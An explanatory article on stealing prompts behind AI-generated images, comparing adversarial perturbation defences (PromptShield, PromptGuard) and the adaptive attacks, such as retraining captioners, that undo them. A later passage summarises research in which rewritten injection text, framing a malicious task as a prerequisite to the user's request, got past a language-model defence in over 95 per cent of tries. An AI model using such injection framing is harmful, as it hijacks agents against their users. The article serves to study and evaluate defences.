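# Why a defence tuned to one attacker's captioning model may fail: adaptive attacks and the transfer of adversarial examples

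## Captioning models, adversarial examples and stolen prompts

Prompt stealing means recovering the text prompt behind an AI-generated picture from the picture alone. It matters mostly to people who sell prompts. On marketplaces such as PromptBase, a seller publishes a sample image, called the showcase, and withholds the prompt that produced it. Buyers pay for the prompt and reuse it to make other pictures in the same style. The showcase has to be public because few people would buy a prompt without seeing what it does. So anyone can download it and try to get the prompt for free with a captioning model (captioner), which writes a text description of an image.

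The seller can protect the showcase images with a protective perturbation, a small change to the pixel values that a person hardly notices but that makes the captioning model describe the picture wrongly. However, the seller has to compute the perturbation against a particular model, and the person stealing the prompt can choose to run a different one.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, estimated that the fifty top sellers on PromptBase sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for about $186,525, or roughly four dollars each. Such a prompt has a subject, which says what the picture shows, and modifiers, which set style or detail. In one of their examples, the subject is "cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest" and the modifiers include "diffuse lighting" and "fantasy". They collected 61,467 pairs of prompts and images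 from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The average subject was 56 characters long, and the average prompt was 237, with eleven modifiers. A person could write down the subject by looking at the picture, but even a perfect caption of it would give the attacker less than a quarter of the text.

### From pixels to a caption

BLIP, the captioner used in the best-documented prompt-stealing systems, captions images using an image encoder and a text decoder. The encoder is a Vision Transformer (ViT), a design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts the image into square patches. BLIP's patches are 16 pixels on a side, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 768 colour values each. A trained matrix turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks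 the patch's position. A stack of layers then mixes information between patches to produce the embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents the image internally. The embedding has one vector for each patch and one for the whole picture.

The text decoder writes the caption one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens already written and, through layers called cross-attention, from the image embedding. Training raises the probability of the captions that belong to the training images. All the decoder's information about the image comes from the encoder's embedding, so a perturbation can spoil the caption only by changing that embedding. The differences between BLIP variants that matter most here are therefore those in the encoder.

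In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the model with image encoders of two sizes. ViT-Base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters, and ViT-Large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 307 million parameters. The two encoders have matrices of different shapes and no weights in common, though they share the patch size, the training objectives and much of the training data. BLIP also shares parameters within a single model. Its text encoder, used to compare an image with a text and judge whether they match, shares its layers with the text decoder that writes captions, except for self-attention (the layers that relate the words of a text to one another). Training updates the image encoder and the text layers together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that this couples the two sides tightly, and that a new language model typically means substantial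 retraining.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes that coupling. It takes an image encoder and a large language model that other groups had already trained, freezes both (leaves their weights unchanged), and trains only a bridge between them. The bridge, called the Q-Former, has 188 million parameters. It uses 32 trainable query vectors to extract information from the encoder's output, and passes 32 vectors of 768 numbers each to the language model. With the smaller of the two encoders tested, this reduces about 263,000 numbers to about 25,000.

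The smaller encoder is the ViT-L/14 from CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. The "14" is the patch size in pixels. The larger encoder is a ViT-g/14 from EVA-CLIP. Fang, Wang and colleagues introduced the underlying network in *EVA* (2022), with 40 layers, vectors of 1,408 numbers and about a billion parameters. They hid some of the patches of each training image and trained the network to reproduce the features that CLIP's ViT-L/14 computes for them. The larger BLIP-2 encoder was therefore trained to reproduce the smaller one's features, but the two don't share weights.

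*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from BLIP-2 with the ViT-g/14 encoder. As in BLIP-2, the encoder and language model stay frozen, and only the Q-Former is trained. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also takes the user's instruction as input, so the features it extracts depend on the task.

| Captioner | Image encoder | Approximate encoder size | Frozen parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (base) | ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, 86 million parameters | none |
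| BLIP (large) | ViT-L/16 | 24 layers, 307 million | none |
| BLIP-2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 24 layers, 0.3 billion; or 40 layers, 1 billion | encoder and language model in pre-training; language model only when fine-tuned for captions |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 40 layers, 1 billion | encoder and language model |

The BLIP-2 row has an exception. When its developers fine-tuned BLIP-2 on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, they updated the image encoder along with the Q-Former. A captioner's name is therefore a poor guide to which image encoder a perturbation will act on. Two captioners called BLIP-2 can have somewhat different encoders, while a pre-trained BLIP-2 and an InstructBLIP can have exactly the same one, even if their language models differ.

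### CLIP as a matcher

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors with the same number of dimensions, so a picture can be compared directly with a phrase, but it does not generate text itself. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their magnitudes, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Generative Models* (2026) describes how training computes the similarity of every image to every text in a batch of N matched pairs and arranges the results in an N-by-N table, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training raises the diagonal entries and lowers the rest.

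CLIP can rank a thousand candidate phrases by how well they match a showcase, but it cannot supply a phrase that is missing from the list. Captioners and matchers complement each other, and prompt stealers use both. CLIP's image encoder can also be used alone to measure how similar two pictures are, and its text encoder to do the same for two prompts.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. In the notation of Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, the maker of the perturbation looks for the change δ to an image x that solves

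maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. No single pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8 of these steps, written as 8/255 when the values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This version is untargeted, since any wrong answer will do. A targeted version steers the model towards one chosen wrong answer.

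An image has one right label for a classifier but many acceptable captions, so the maker of an adversarial example for a captioner has to decide what L should measure. L can measure how improbable a correct caption is under the model. It can instead measure how far the embedding of the changed image has moved from that of the original, which requires only the encoder and no captions.

Eight steps out of 255 are enough because a picture has so many pixels. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times its gradient, which is how fast the loss grows as that value goes up. Under a budget that applies to each value separately, the loss rises most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The total rise is then ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute sizes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels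 has 150,528 values, and the change to each one pushes the loss up.

Making that move once is the fast gradient sign method. The linear estimate holds only near the starting point, however, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a version that takes many small moves and recomputes the gradient after each. Its name there is the basic iterative method, BIM; *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that I-FGSM is another name for it. One step has the form

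xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y)) ), with x₀ = x

and works as follows:

1. Run the current image through the model and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and keep only its sign.
3. Add α, the step size, where the sign is positive and subtract it where the sign is negative.
4. Clip: pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255.

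Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, with ε = 8 and α = 1. A gradient of +0.003 raises the value to 121, as would a gradient of +3, because each step uses only the gradient's sign. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 128 after eight steps. A ninth step gives 129, which is over budget, so clipping returns it to 128. If changes to other pixels then turn the gradient negative, the next step lowers the value to 127. A red value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum, even though the budget would allow 258.

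Step 2 is a problem for a seller because computing the gradient requires passing the error back through the model's own weights. Having the weights is called the white-box setting, and not having them the black-box setting. A common approach in the black-box setting is to compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that it also misleads the target model. The degree to which it does so is called its transfer.

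According to Gu and colleagues, the most popular measure of transfer is the fooling rate, Q/P, where P is the number of images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the other model. The rate leaves out images that never fooled the surrogate. If only ten images in a hundred fool the surrogate and nine of those also fool the other model, the fooling rate is 90 per cent, so a high rate alone does not mean that most images are safe.

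### PromptStealer and Prometheus

Shen and colleagues built PromptStealer, the first dedicated system for stealing prompts, around the division of a prompt into subject and modifiers. For the subject, they fine-tuned both the encoder and the decoder of BLIP on the subjects in the Lexica data. They did this because ordinary captioners tend to produce generic words, such as "a dog" where a prompt would name the breed, and are trained mostly on photographs, whereas showcases come in many art styles.

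The attack identifies modifiers with ML-Decoder, a classifier that can assign many labels to an image at once. Lexica contains 77,616 distinct modifiers, most of them rare, and the classifier's labels are the 7,672 that occur more than ten times. The classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and every label above 0.6 is added to the stolen prompt after the subject.

Prompts stolen in this way had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the true ones, measured on CLIP text embeddings. An off-the-shelf BLIP caption used as the whole prompt scored 0.19, and one from a BLIP fine-tuned on Lexica scored 0.45. Much of the improvement seems to come from the classifier, because the score was still 0.66 when an ordinary BLIP supplied the subject and the classifier was left in place. Human raters, who judged only ten target images, scored the likeness of the regenerated pictures at 3.55 out of 5 with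 the ordinary BLIP, compared with 4.45 for the full method. The main tests used pictures from the same gallery as the training data. On ten prompts from real marketplaces, the similarity fell to 0.63, and the overlap between stolen and true modifiers fell from 0.43 to 0.22.

A fixed list of labels is an obvious weakness, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed their system, Prometheus, to work without a trained classifier. It first runs BLIP on the showcase 400 times, with enough randomness in the word choice that the captions differ. A grammar tool then extracts noun phrases ("red car") and prepositional phrases ("during a sunset") from the captions, and Prometheus adds these to a ready-made list of style modifiers. It uses many captions because any single one tends to miss things. In one example,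 BLIP describes the superhero Black Panther only as a hero in a black costume. The ready-made list covered 77.8 per cent of the true modifiers in their data, and adding the caption phrases raised this to 95.8 per cent.

CLIP then ranks the candidates. Prometheus does not compare each modifier with the showcase by itself. It takes the prompt as it stands, p, and asks how much closer to the showcase s the text comes when modifier m joins it:

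score(m) = cos( T(p + m), I(s) ) − cos( T(p), I(s) )

where T and I are CLIP's text and image encoders. Ranking in context agreed better with the similarity between recovered and true prompts than ranking modifiers alone did, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.37.

That is still a rough guide, so in the last stage Prometheus tests the candidate modifiers one at a time with an image generator. It adds a modifier to the prompt, generates a picture, and keeps the modifier only if the picture is closer to the showcase than before by more than a small threshold. It runs 200 trials by default, and the whole theft takes about two minutes. The trials carry no fee because the generator runs on the attacker's own machine.

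Zhao and colleagues judge the result by three scores, the first two of which also steer the search:

- The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the showcase and of the picture that the stolen prompt produces. It reflects shared content and style, and higher means closer.
- LPIPS compares the same two pictures through the internal features of a neural network, in a way designed to follow human perception. It is a distance, so lower means closer.
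- SBERT leaves the pictures aside. It is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the stolen prompt and the true one.

A theft counts as successful when the SBERT score exceeds 0.8. On 24 showcases from commercial marketplaces, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the local generator, the success rate was 62.5 per cent for Prometheus, 37.5 per cent for PromptStealer and 16.7 per cent for BLIP alone. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that has long had stronger successors, reached 33.3 per cent by describing the picture.

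Each of the 24 showcases accounts for about four points in these percentages. The average SBERT score for Prometheus was 0.799, almost exactly at the cut-off, so a slight shift in the scores can turn many successes into failures or the reverse. The ranking of the methods seems more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

A newer system, *PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the split between subject and modifiers but recovers the subject by reinforcement learning and the modifiers by a randomised search.

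### Who attacks whom

In prompt stealing, the defender makes the adversarial example and the attacker owns the model that it must fool. Most research on adversarial examples assumes instead that an attacker perturbs the image and that the model's legitimate owner wants it to work properly. A captioner's resistance to perturbation, normally a good thing, therefore helps the attacker steal prompts, and the defender can protect them with techniques that researchers developed to make attacks transfer.

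The reversal also gives the attacker the last move. In the usual black-box setting, the maker of the perturbation can often send trial images to the target model and adjust. A seller cannot do this with a thief's private copy of BLIP, and probably never learns which model the thief ran. Once the showcase is online, the perturbation is fixed, at least in the copies people have already downloaded. The attacker can take as long as they like, try several captioners on the same file, and check the captions against the picture.

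A defence also has to fool more than one model. PromptStealer feeds the showcase to two networks, the fine-tuned BLIP and the modifier classifier. Prometheus feeds it to BLIP, to CLIP for the ranking, and to the CLIP and LPIPS comparisons that decide which modifiers stay. The attacker can replace any of these without changing the others. Both groups also proposed a defence computed with white-box access to parts of their own attack. PromptShield was computed against PromptStealer's classifier, and PromptGuard against the BLIP and CLIP models in Prometheus. When Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker a BLIP with a ViT-Large encoder instead of the ViT-Base one that PromptGuard had used, the protection disappeared.

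## How a perturbation is tuned to one attacker's model

Before computing a protective perturbation, a seller has to decide which of the thief's models to mislead and what that model should output instead. Shen and colleagues designed PromptShield to make a classifier overlook the artists named in a prompt, while Zhao and colleagues designed PromptGuard to move the showcase's embeddings in BLIP and CLIP as far as possible from their original values.

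### PromptShield and the artist modifiers

PromptStealer uses a fine-tuned BLIP for the subject and a classifier for the modifiers, and a perturbation could mislead either. Shen and colleagues targeted the classifier because a thief who can see the picture can correct the subject by hand. When they corrected failed thefts this way, changing "maltese terrier dog" to "havanese dog" in one and "a young man" to the character's name in another, the regenerated pictures were much closer to the originals. A missing modifier is harder to spot because a prompt contains many of them, and nobody can tell from a picture that its prompt included "sharp focus" but not "smooth".

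Among the modifiers they chose artists' names. These make up about 14 per cent of the modifiers in an average prompt, they have a strong effect on style, and the artists have an interest of their own in being hard to copy. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the true list of modifiers, which the seller knows, and delete the artists. The shortened list is the target.
2. Define a loss that grows as the scores from the thief's classifier get further from the target.
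3. Run the iterative method described earlier (I-FGSM) for 100 steps with the sign reversed, because the maker now wants the loss to fall.

The seller is therefore trying to make the classifier name no artists, rather than the wrong ones. Shen and colleagues repeated the test with a second method, C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It controls the size of the perturbation through a term in the loss. The table gives the results for both methods. For modifiers, similarity is the number of modifiers that appear in both the stolen and true prompts, divided by the number that appear in either.

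| Measure | No defence | I-FGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Medium ("digital art") | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Movement ("fantasy art") | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Trending (websites, such as ArtStation) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Flavor (the rest, such as "highly detailed") | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| All modifiers | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Human-rated similarity of the pictures, 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 1.85 | 2.50 |

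With I-FGSM, the artists almost vanish from the stolen prompt, and the human rating drops by 2.6 points on a five-point scale, to about the level labelled "slightly similar" in the rating guide. A plain BLIP caption with no modifiers scored 1.65. Only two people did the rating, on ten images, so the exact figure means little, but a drop that large is hard to put down to chance. The automatic measure, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the original and regenerated pictures, fell less, from 0.80 to 0.71. The plain caption scored 0.65 on this measure.

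Oddly, the stolen prompts got better overall, with modifier similarity rising from 0.43 to 0.74. Shen and colleagues suggest that an image with less information about artists leaves the classifier more capacity for the other modifiers. The choice of target seems a better explanation. Optimising towards the true list without its artists raises the score of every other true modifier, including those the classifier would have missed on the clean image. If the optimisation succeeded completely, the thief would get the true list minus the artists, and the similarity would be about 0.86, which is not far above the observed 0.74. The C&W run also counts against the capacity explanation. It too removed most of the artists, but no other category improved, presumably because it got less close to its target.

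So a seller who uses PromptShield gives the thief a more accurate list of everything except the artists. That may still be worthwhile for the seller if the style depends on the artists. However, a thief who suspects that an artist is missing could use an image generator to test the most common names, such as Greg Rutkowski, which appears in nearly a fifth of the Lexica prompts. Prometheus tests modifiers of every kind this way, but Shen and colleagues did not evaluate it against PromptShield.

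Shen and colleagues set the budget ε to 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would allow changes of up to 51 steps out of 255, which anyone would notice. The measured changes were much smaller, with a mean squared error of 0.0007 between the original and protected images, or a typical change of about 7 steps on the same scale. Either most pixels stayed far below the limit or the 0.2 refers to some other scale, so it isn't safe to compare it directly with the 8/255 used for PromptGuard. For C&W, the mean squared error was 0.08, more than a hundred times larger. They also call that perturbation invisible, which is hard to reconcile with such a large error.

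### PromptGuard and the embeddings

PromptShield is no use against Prometheus, which has no trained classifier to supply the gradients. Zhao and colleagues therefore left it out of their tests and built PromptGuard around the BLIP and CLIP models that Prometheus does use. The protected image ŝ is the solution of

minimise α · cos( B(s), B(ŝ) ) + β · cos( C(s), C(ŝ) ) over ŝ, subject to ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

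where s is the original showcase, and B and C are the embeddings that BLIP and CLIP compute from an image. Both weights, α and β, are 0.5. The budget is 8/255, and the optimisation runs for 200 steps of the basic iterative method.

This objective is untargeted, so the seller does not choose what BLIP writes instead. The loss starts at 1 and falls as the embeddings rotate away from their original directions. A large enough rotation should make BLIP's decoder describe something else.

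At the starting point, where ŝ equals s, both cosines are at their maximum, so the gradient is zero. The iterative method cannot move from there because it uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step. The usual remedy is to start from a copy of the image with a little random noise added.

Shen and colleagues' reason for not attacking the captioner applies only partly to Prometheus, where BLIP's captions supply many of the candidate modifiers as well as the subject. A wrong caption therefore hinders the attack more than a wrong subject alone would. A thief could still type in the right subject and use the ready-made list of style modifiers, which covers most of the true ones.

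Zhao and colleagues compared PromptGuard with three simpler measures on the same 24 marketplace showcases. The first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 steps out of 255, the second laid a four-by-four grid over the picture (a puzzle effect), and the third repeated the text "@watermark" across it. Sellers on PromptBase already used puzzle effects and watermarks, and the marketplace also gave them a watermark editor after Shen and colleagues reported their attack to it. In the table, a theft again counts as successful if its SBERT score is above 0.8.

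| Defence | Successful thefts | Average SBERT score | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Puzzle effect | 61.1% | 0.799 | 0.882 |
| Random noise | 58.3% | 0.795 | 0.887 |
| Text watermark | 41.7% | 0.788 | 0.829 |
| PromptGuard | 27.8% | 0.774 | 0.824 |

Each experiment ran three times, and the percentages fit a total of 72 runs. Prometheus succeeded in 45 of them without a defence and in 20 with PromptGuard. The puzzle effect and the noise changed the result by only one run and three runs, which is negligible. PromptGuard's reduction of 25 runs is a real effect, but the success rate exaggerates it, because the average score was already at the cut-off without a defence and PromptGuard lowered it by only 0.025. Many of the thefts it prevented were probably near misses, and a stolen prompt that scores 0.78 still has most of the original's meaning.

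The failure of random noise shows why a perturbation has to be computed. The noise was stronger than anything PromptGuard may add, if the standard deviation of 25 applied as stated. (Elsewhere Zhao and colleagues describe the noise as held to the same ε.) But random noise isn't based on the gradient, so about half the pixel values move in the direction that changes the embedding as desired and half move against it, and the effects mostly cancel. If all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel picture had equally large gradients, a computed perturbation would add up 150,528 small pushes, while random signs of the same size would leave a net push of roughly the square root of that number, about 388. The computed perturbation would then be nearly 400 times as effective. Real gradients are uneven, which shrinks the ratio, but it remains very large. The drawback is that the gradient belongs to one particular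 model.

The watermark nearly matched PromptGuard on the CLIP score, but it visibly covers the picture meant to attract buyers. Li and colleagues, who built the newer attack PROMPTMINER, retested noise, puzzle and watermark and found smaller effects. The watermark lowered PROMPTMINER's SBERT score only from 0.591 to 0.583, and the puzzle effect, the strongest of the three on that measure, lowered it to 0.561. They did not test PromptGuard.

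### Why CLIP hardly moved

PromptGuard's loss levelled off at about 0.45, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that nearly all of the fall came from BLIP. With equal weights, a loss of 0.45 means that the two cosines add up to 0.9. If CLIP's cosine was still 0.9, BLIP's must have dropped to zero, which would put its new embedding at right angles to the old one. In practice, PromptGuard perturbed images against BLIP and gave very little protection against CLIP. CLIP could go on ranking the ready-made modifiers much as before, which may partly explain why the average SBERT score fell so little.

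Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. They write that CLIP is inherently robust to adversarial perturbations because it was trained on LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images, whereas BLIP is fragile because it was trained on far fewer.

The premise is doubtful. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust CLIP* that the original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Some later models of the same design were trained on LAION, and Zhao and colleagues may have used one of those, though they cite the original CLIP paper. BLIP's developers used up to 129 million images, most of them from LAION. The original CLIP's training set was therefore roughly three times as large as BLIP's largest.

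More importantly, CLIP is not robust. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked two models that describe images, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, both of which use CLIP's ViT-L/14 as a frozen image encoder. With a budget of 2/255, a quarter of PromptGuard's, LLaVA's caption score on COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 4.0, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 79.7 to 1.5. Because the attack used gradients from the whole captioner, these results alone don't show whether the weakness was in CLIP or the language model. The group then replaced only the image encoder with a version fine-tuned on adversarial images to keep the embedding of a perturbed image close to that of the clean one, and LLaVA's score under attack rose to 53.6. This adversarial training made the difference, and it used only ImageNet, a set of photographs far smaller than CLIP's own training data, and about 0.2 per cent of the computing effort of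 the original training.

Other work also finds CLIP vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, write that such inputs can shift CLIP's embeddings significantly, which is what PromptGuard's second term is meant to do. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes models based on CLIP as highly vulnerable despite their web-scale training data, and its remedy is to train on adversarial images from the start. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning has made CLIP considerably less accurate on clean images. If robustness requires such a loss of accuracy, an ordinary CLIP model is unlikely to have become robust by accident.

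The most direct comparison comes from a different group. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) had white-box access to both kinds of model and used the same budget of 8/255, with 100 steps. They altered an image to bring its embedding close to that of an unrelated sentence. The similarity rose from 0.142 to 0.570 on a CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder, and from 0.138 to 0.679 on BLIP. Pictures generated from the sentence scored only 0.313 on CLIP and 0.286 on BLIP. The similarity rose more on BLIP, so BLIP may be the more fragile of the two. But even on CLIP, the altered image matched the sentence much better than a picture generated from it did.

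There is also evidence from prompt stealing itself. Shen and colleagues computed PromptShield's perturbation against CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool that takes a caption from BLIP and adds the modifiers that CLIP ranks highest. The similarity between original and regenerated pictures fell from 0.77 to 0.51, with a smaller perturbation than the one they used against PromptStealer. In one example, a portrait of a pirate, the perturbation changed the modifiers CLIP chose but not BLIP's caption. The caption was still "a man with long hair and a beard", while the modifiers now included "portrait of realistic crow".

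The amount of training data does not predict robustness well. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP-type models with the same ViT-L/14 architecture but different training sets. The model trained on DFN-2B, a quality-filtered set of about two billion pairs, did worse under heavy occlusion than one trained on 400 million. The comparison is only indirect, because the paper tested cruder changes than gradient-based perturbations, such as covering part of the picture or shifting its colours. Still, the differences in robustness were more closely related to how the developers had selected the data than to how much they used.

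If a perturbation can lower CLIP's cosine, something in PromptGuard's set-up must have prevented it, possibly the way the BLIP and CLIP terms share each step. The iterative method adds their gradients and keeps only the sign of the sum, so wherever the two disagree, the step follows the larger one. For example, if raising a pixel's red value would lower BLIP's cosine at a rate of 0.003 and raise CLIP's at a rate of 0.001, the method raises the value, even though this makes the perturbation slightly less effective against CLIP. If BLIP's gradients are larger at most pixels, they determine almost all of the perturbation, however vulnerable CLIP is. Once BLIP's cosine stops falling, CLIP's gradients should have more influence, but by then many pixels are at the limit of the budget, and moving them back would undo the effect on BLIP.

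The two cosines may also be on different scales. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a method called PH2P recovered prompts that were often gibberish, yet the pictures made from them had average CLIP similarities to the showcase of 0.49 to 0.82. A CLIP cosine of 0.6 can therefore go with very different content, and a modest fall in the CLIP term might harm the ranking more than it seems to. If BLIP's embeddings of unrelated pictures lie further apart, equal weights favour BLIP.

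Image size could also contribute. Zhao, Pang and colleagues list BLIP's input as 384 pixels on a side, while CLIP's original ViT-L/14 encoder takes 224, so a perturbation can change almost three times as many pixel values in BLIP's input.

An experiment that set α to zero, so that the whole budget went to CLIP, would help to separate these explanations by showing how far CLIP's cosine falls. Zhao and colleagues report no such run. On the published evidence, the cosine would probably fall a long way. If so, the weakness lies in the balance between the two terms, which a better-designed objective could correct. PromptGuard currently depends almost entirely on BLIP, which an attacker can easily replace.

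### What the seller has to know

Both defences are effective only if the seller is right about several things at once.

- The architecture of the model. A gradient passes back through particular layers, with a particular patch size and width, and PromptGuard already failed against a BLIP with a larger encoder.
- The weights. Two copies of the same architecture can have different weights and therefore different gradients. Prometheus uses a public BLIP without any further training, so a seller who guesses the version can download exactly the same file. PromptStealer's classifier and its fine-tuned BLIP are the thief's own. Shen and colleagues had access to the classifier because they had trained it, and they call this a strong assumption and the main weakness of their defence. They also found that retraining the classifier on protected images undoes much of the effect.
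- The pipeline. PromptShield requires the thief to use a modifier classifier, and PromptGuard requires a captioner and a matcher that both work from the embeddings the seller has disturbed. Shen and colleagues tried using the perturbation they had computed against CLIP Interrogator to protect images from PromptStealer. They give no figures and say only that the results were not promising.
- An artist in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues point out that many marketplace prompts name none, and that PromptShield then has nothing to remove. The consequence is worse than they suggest. With no artist to delete, the target is the complete and correct list of modifiers, and a seller who ran the procedure anyway would be optimising the showcase to help the thief's classifier read it.

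## How attackers adapt by retraining, cleaning and waiting

A thief can change most of what PromptShield and PromptGuard depend on. A thief who knows that a seller perturbs showcase images can retrain the captioning model on perturbed images, clean an image before captioning it, use a different captioner, or keep the image until a better model appears. Each of these is an adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

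### Assuming that the attacker knows the defence

A defence should hold against people who know how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies it to adversarial examples: an adaptive attack comes after the defence is final, and if the defence changes, the attack may change too. It is realistic to assume that prompt stealers know the defence, because the researchers who design the defences also publish them.

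Most of the evidence for the rule comes from research in which a classifier's owner defends it and the maker of the perturbation tries to get around the defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested each of ten methods for detecting adversarial images against makers with three levels of knowledge. One did not know the detector existed, another knew everything about it, including its weights, and a third knew its type and how its owner had trained it.

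One of the ten methods retrained the classifier with an extra category for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 per cent of adversarial images when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker computed the perturbation against the retrained network, every attempt succeeded, and the changes to the images were only about 10 per cent larger. Another method blurred each image by averaging over three-by-three squares of pixels. This corrected the classifier's answer for 80 per cent of adversarial images when the attacker had not expected it. But the blur is simple arithmetic, so an attacker who knows about it can treat it as another layer of the network and pass the gradient back through it. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the perturbations did not have to be any larger than before.

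None of the ten methods withstood a maker of perturbations with full knowledge. Prompt sellers also make perturbations, but they are in the position of the maker who lacked that knowledge, because they cannot pass a gradient through a blur that the thief will add next month or a network that the thief has yet to retrain. The 98.5 and 80 per cent figures are therefore a better guide to sellers' prospects than the later successes.

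Results for the most resistant of the ten methods support the same conclusion. This method switched off random parts of the network on each run and flagged images for which the answers varied. To beat it, the maker needed a perturbation that worked whichever parts were off, which took about five times as much distortion on small colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner attribute the increase to the need for transfer, since a maker who cannot predict which version of the network will process the image has almost as hard a task as one who does not know the network at all. On the same photographs, a perturbation that transferred to a separately trained network needed about four times the distortion of one for a known network. Those changes were still invisible, but a seller who already uses the whole of an 8/255 budget cannot add more distortion.

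Researchers came to accept that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks, but found this harder to do well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences whose designers had tested them this way rose from nearly zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around every one using only known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies this conclusion by introducing a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts. On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool found between 3 and 51 per cent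 more adversarial examples than the standard automatic test, and on the others it did about as well or better.

Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models. They studied twelve, some meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content and others meant to stop malicious text in a document from redirecting the model. The reported success rate of malicious inputs in most of the original tests was close to zero, but inputs adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that request. Malicious texts from an existing collection worked as rarely as 1 per cent of the time, but a search that kept rewriting the text and checking the result raised this to over 95 per cent. One text that worked presented the malicious task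 as something the model had to do before it could carry out the user's request, so repeating the request did not help.

By this standard, the main tests of PromptShield and PromptGuard were easy, because each group tested its perturbation on the same unchanged models it had used to compute it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls success in a non-adaptive test necessary but not sufficient, and says such tests are of very limited use. Both groups also ran harder tests, in which Zhao and colleagues swapped the BLIP encoder and Shen and colleagues retrained the classifier.

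### Retraining on protected images

Shen and colleagues trained PromptStealer's modifier classifier on images protected by PromptShield, paired with their true modifiers, including the artists. The table compares the result with their earlier results.

| Measure | No defence | PromptShield | PromptShield, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of prompts (CLIP text embeddings) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
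| Overlap of modifiers | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Similarity of pictures (CLIP image embeddings) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Human-rated similarity of the pictures, 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 1.85 | 4.05 |

A simplified classifier shows why retraining helps. Suppose it computes an artist's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Within the budget ε, the perturbation that lowers the score most is δ = −ε · sign(w), and its effect on the score is w·δ, a negative number. The thief now trains on the protected image x + δ, with the artist in the label. Training raises the score by adding a small positive multiple c of the input to the weights:

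w → w + c(x + δ)

With the new weights, the effect of the same perturbation on the score is

w·δ + c(x·δ + ‖δ‖²)

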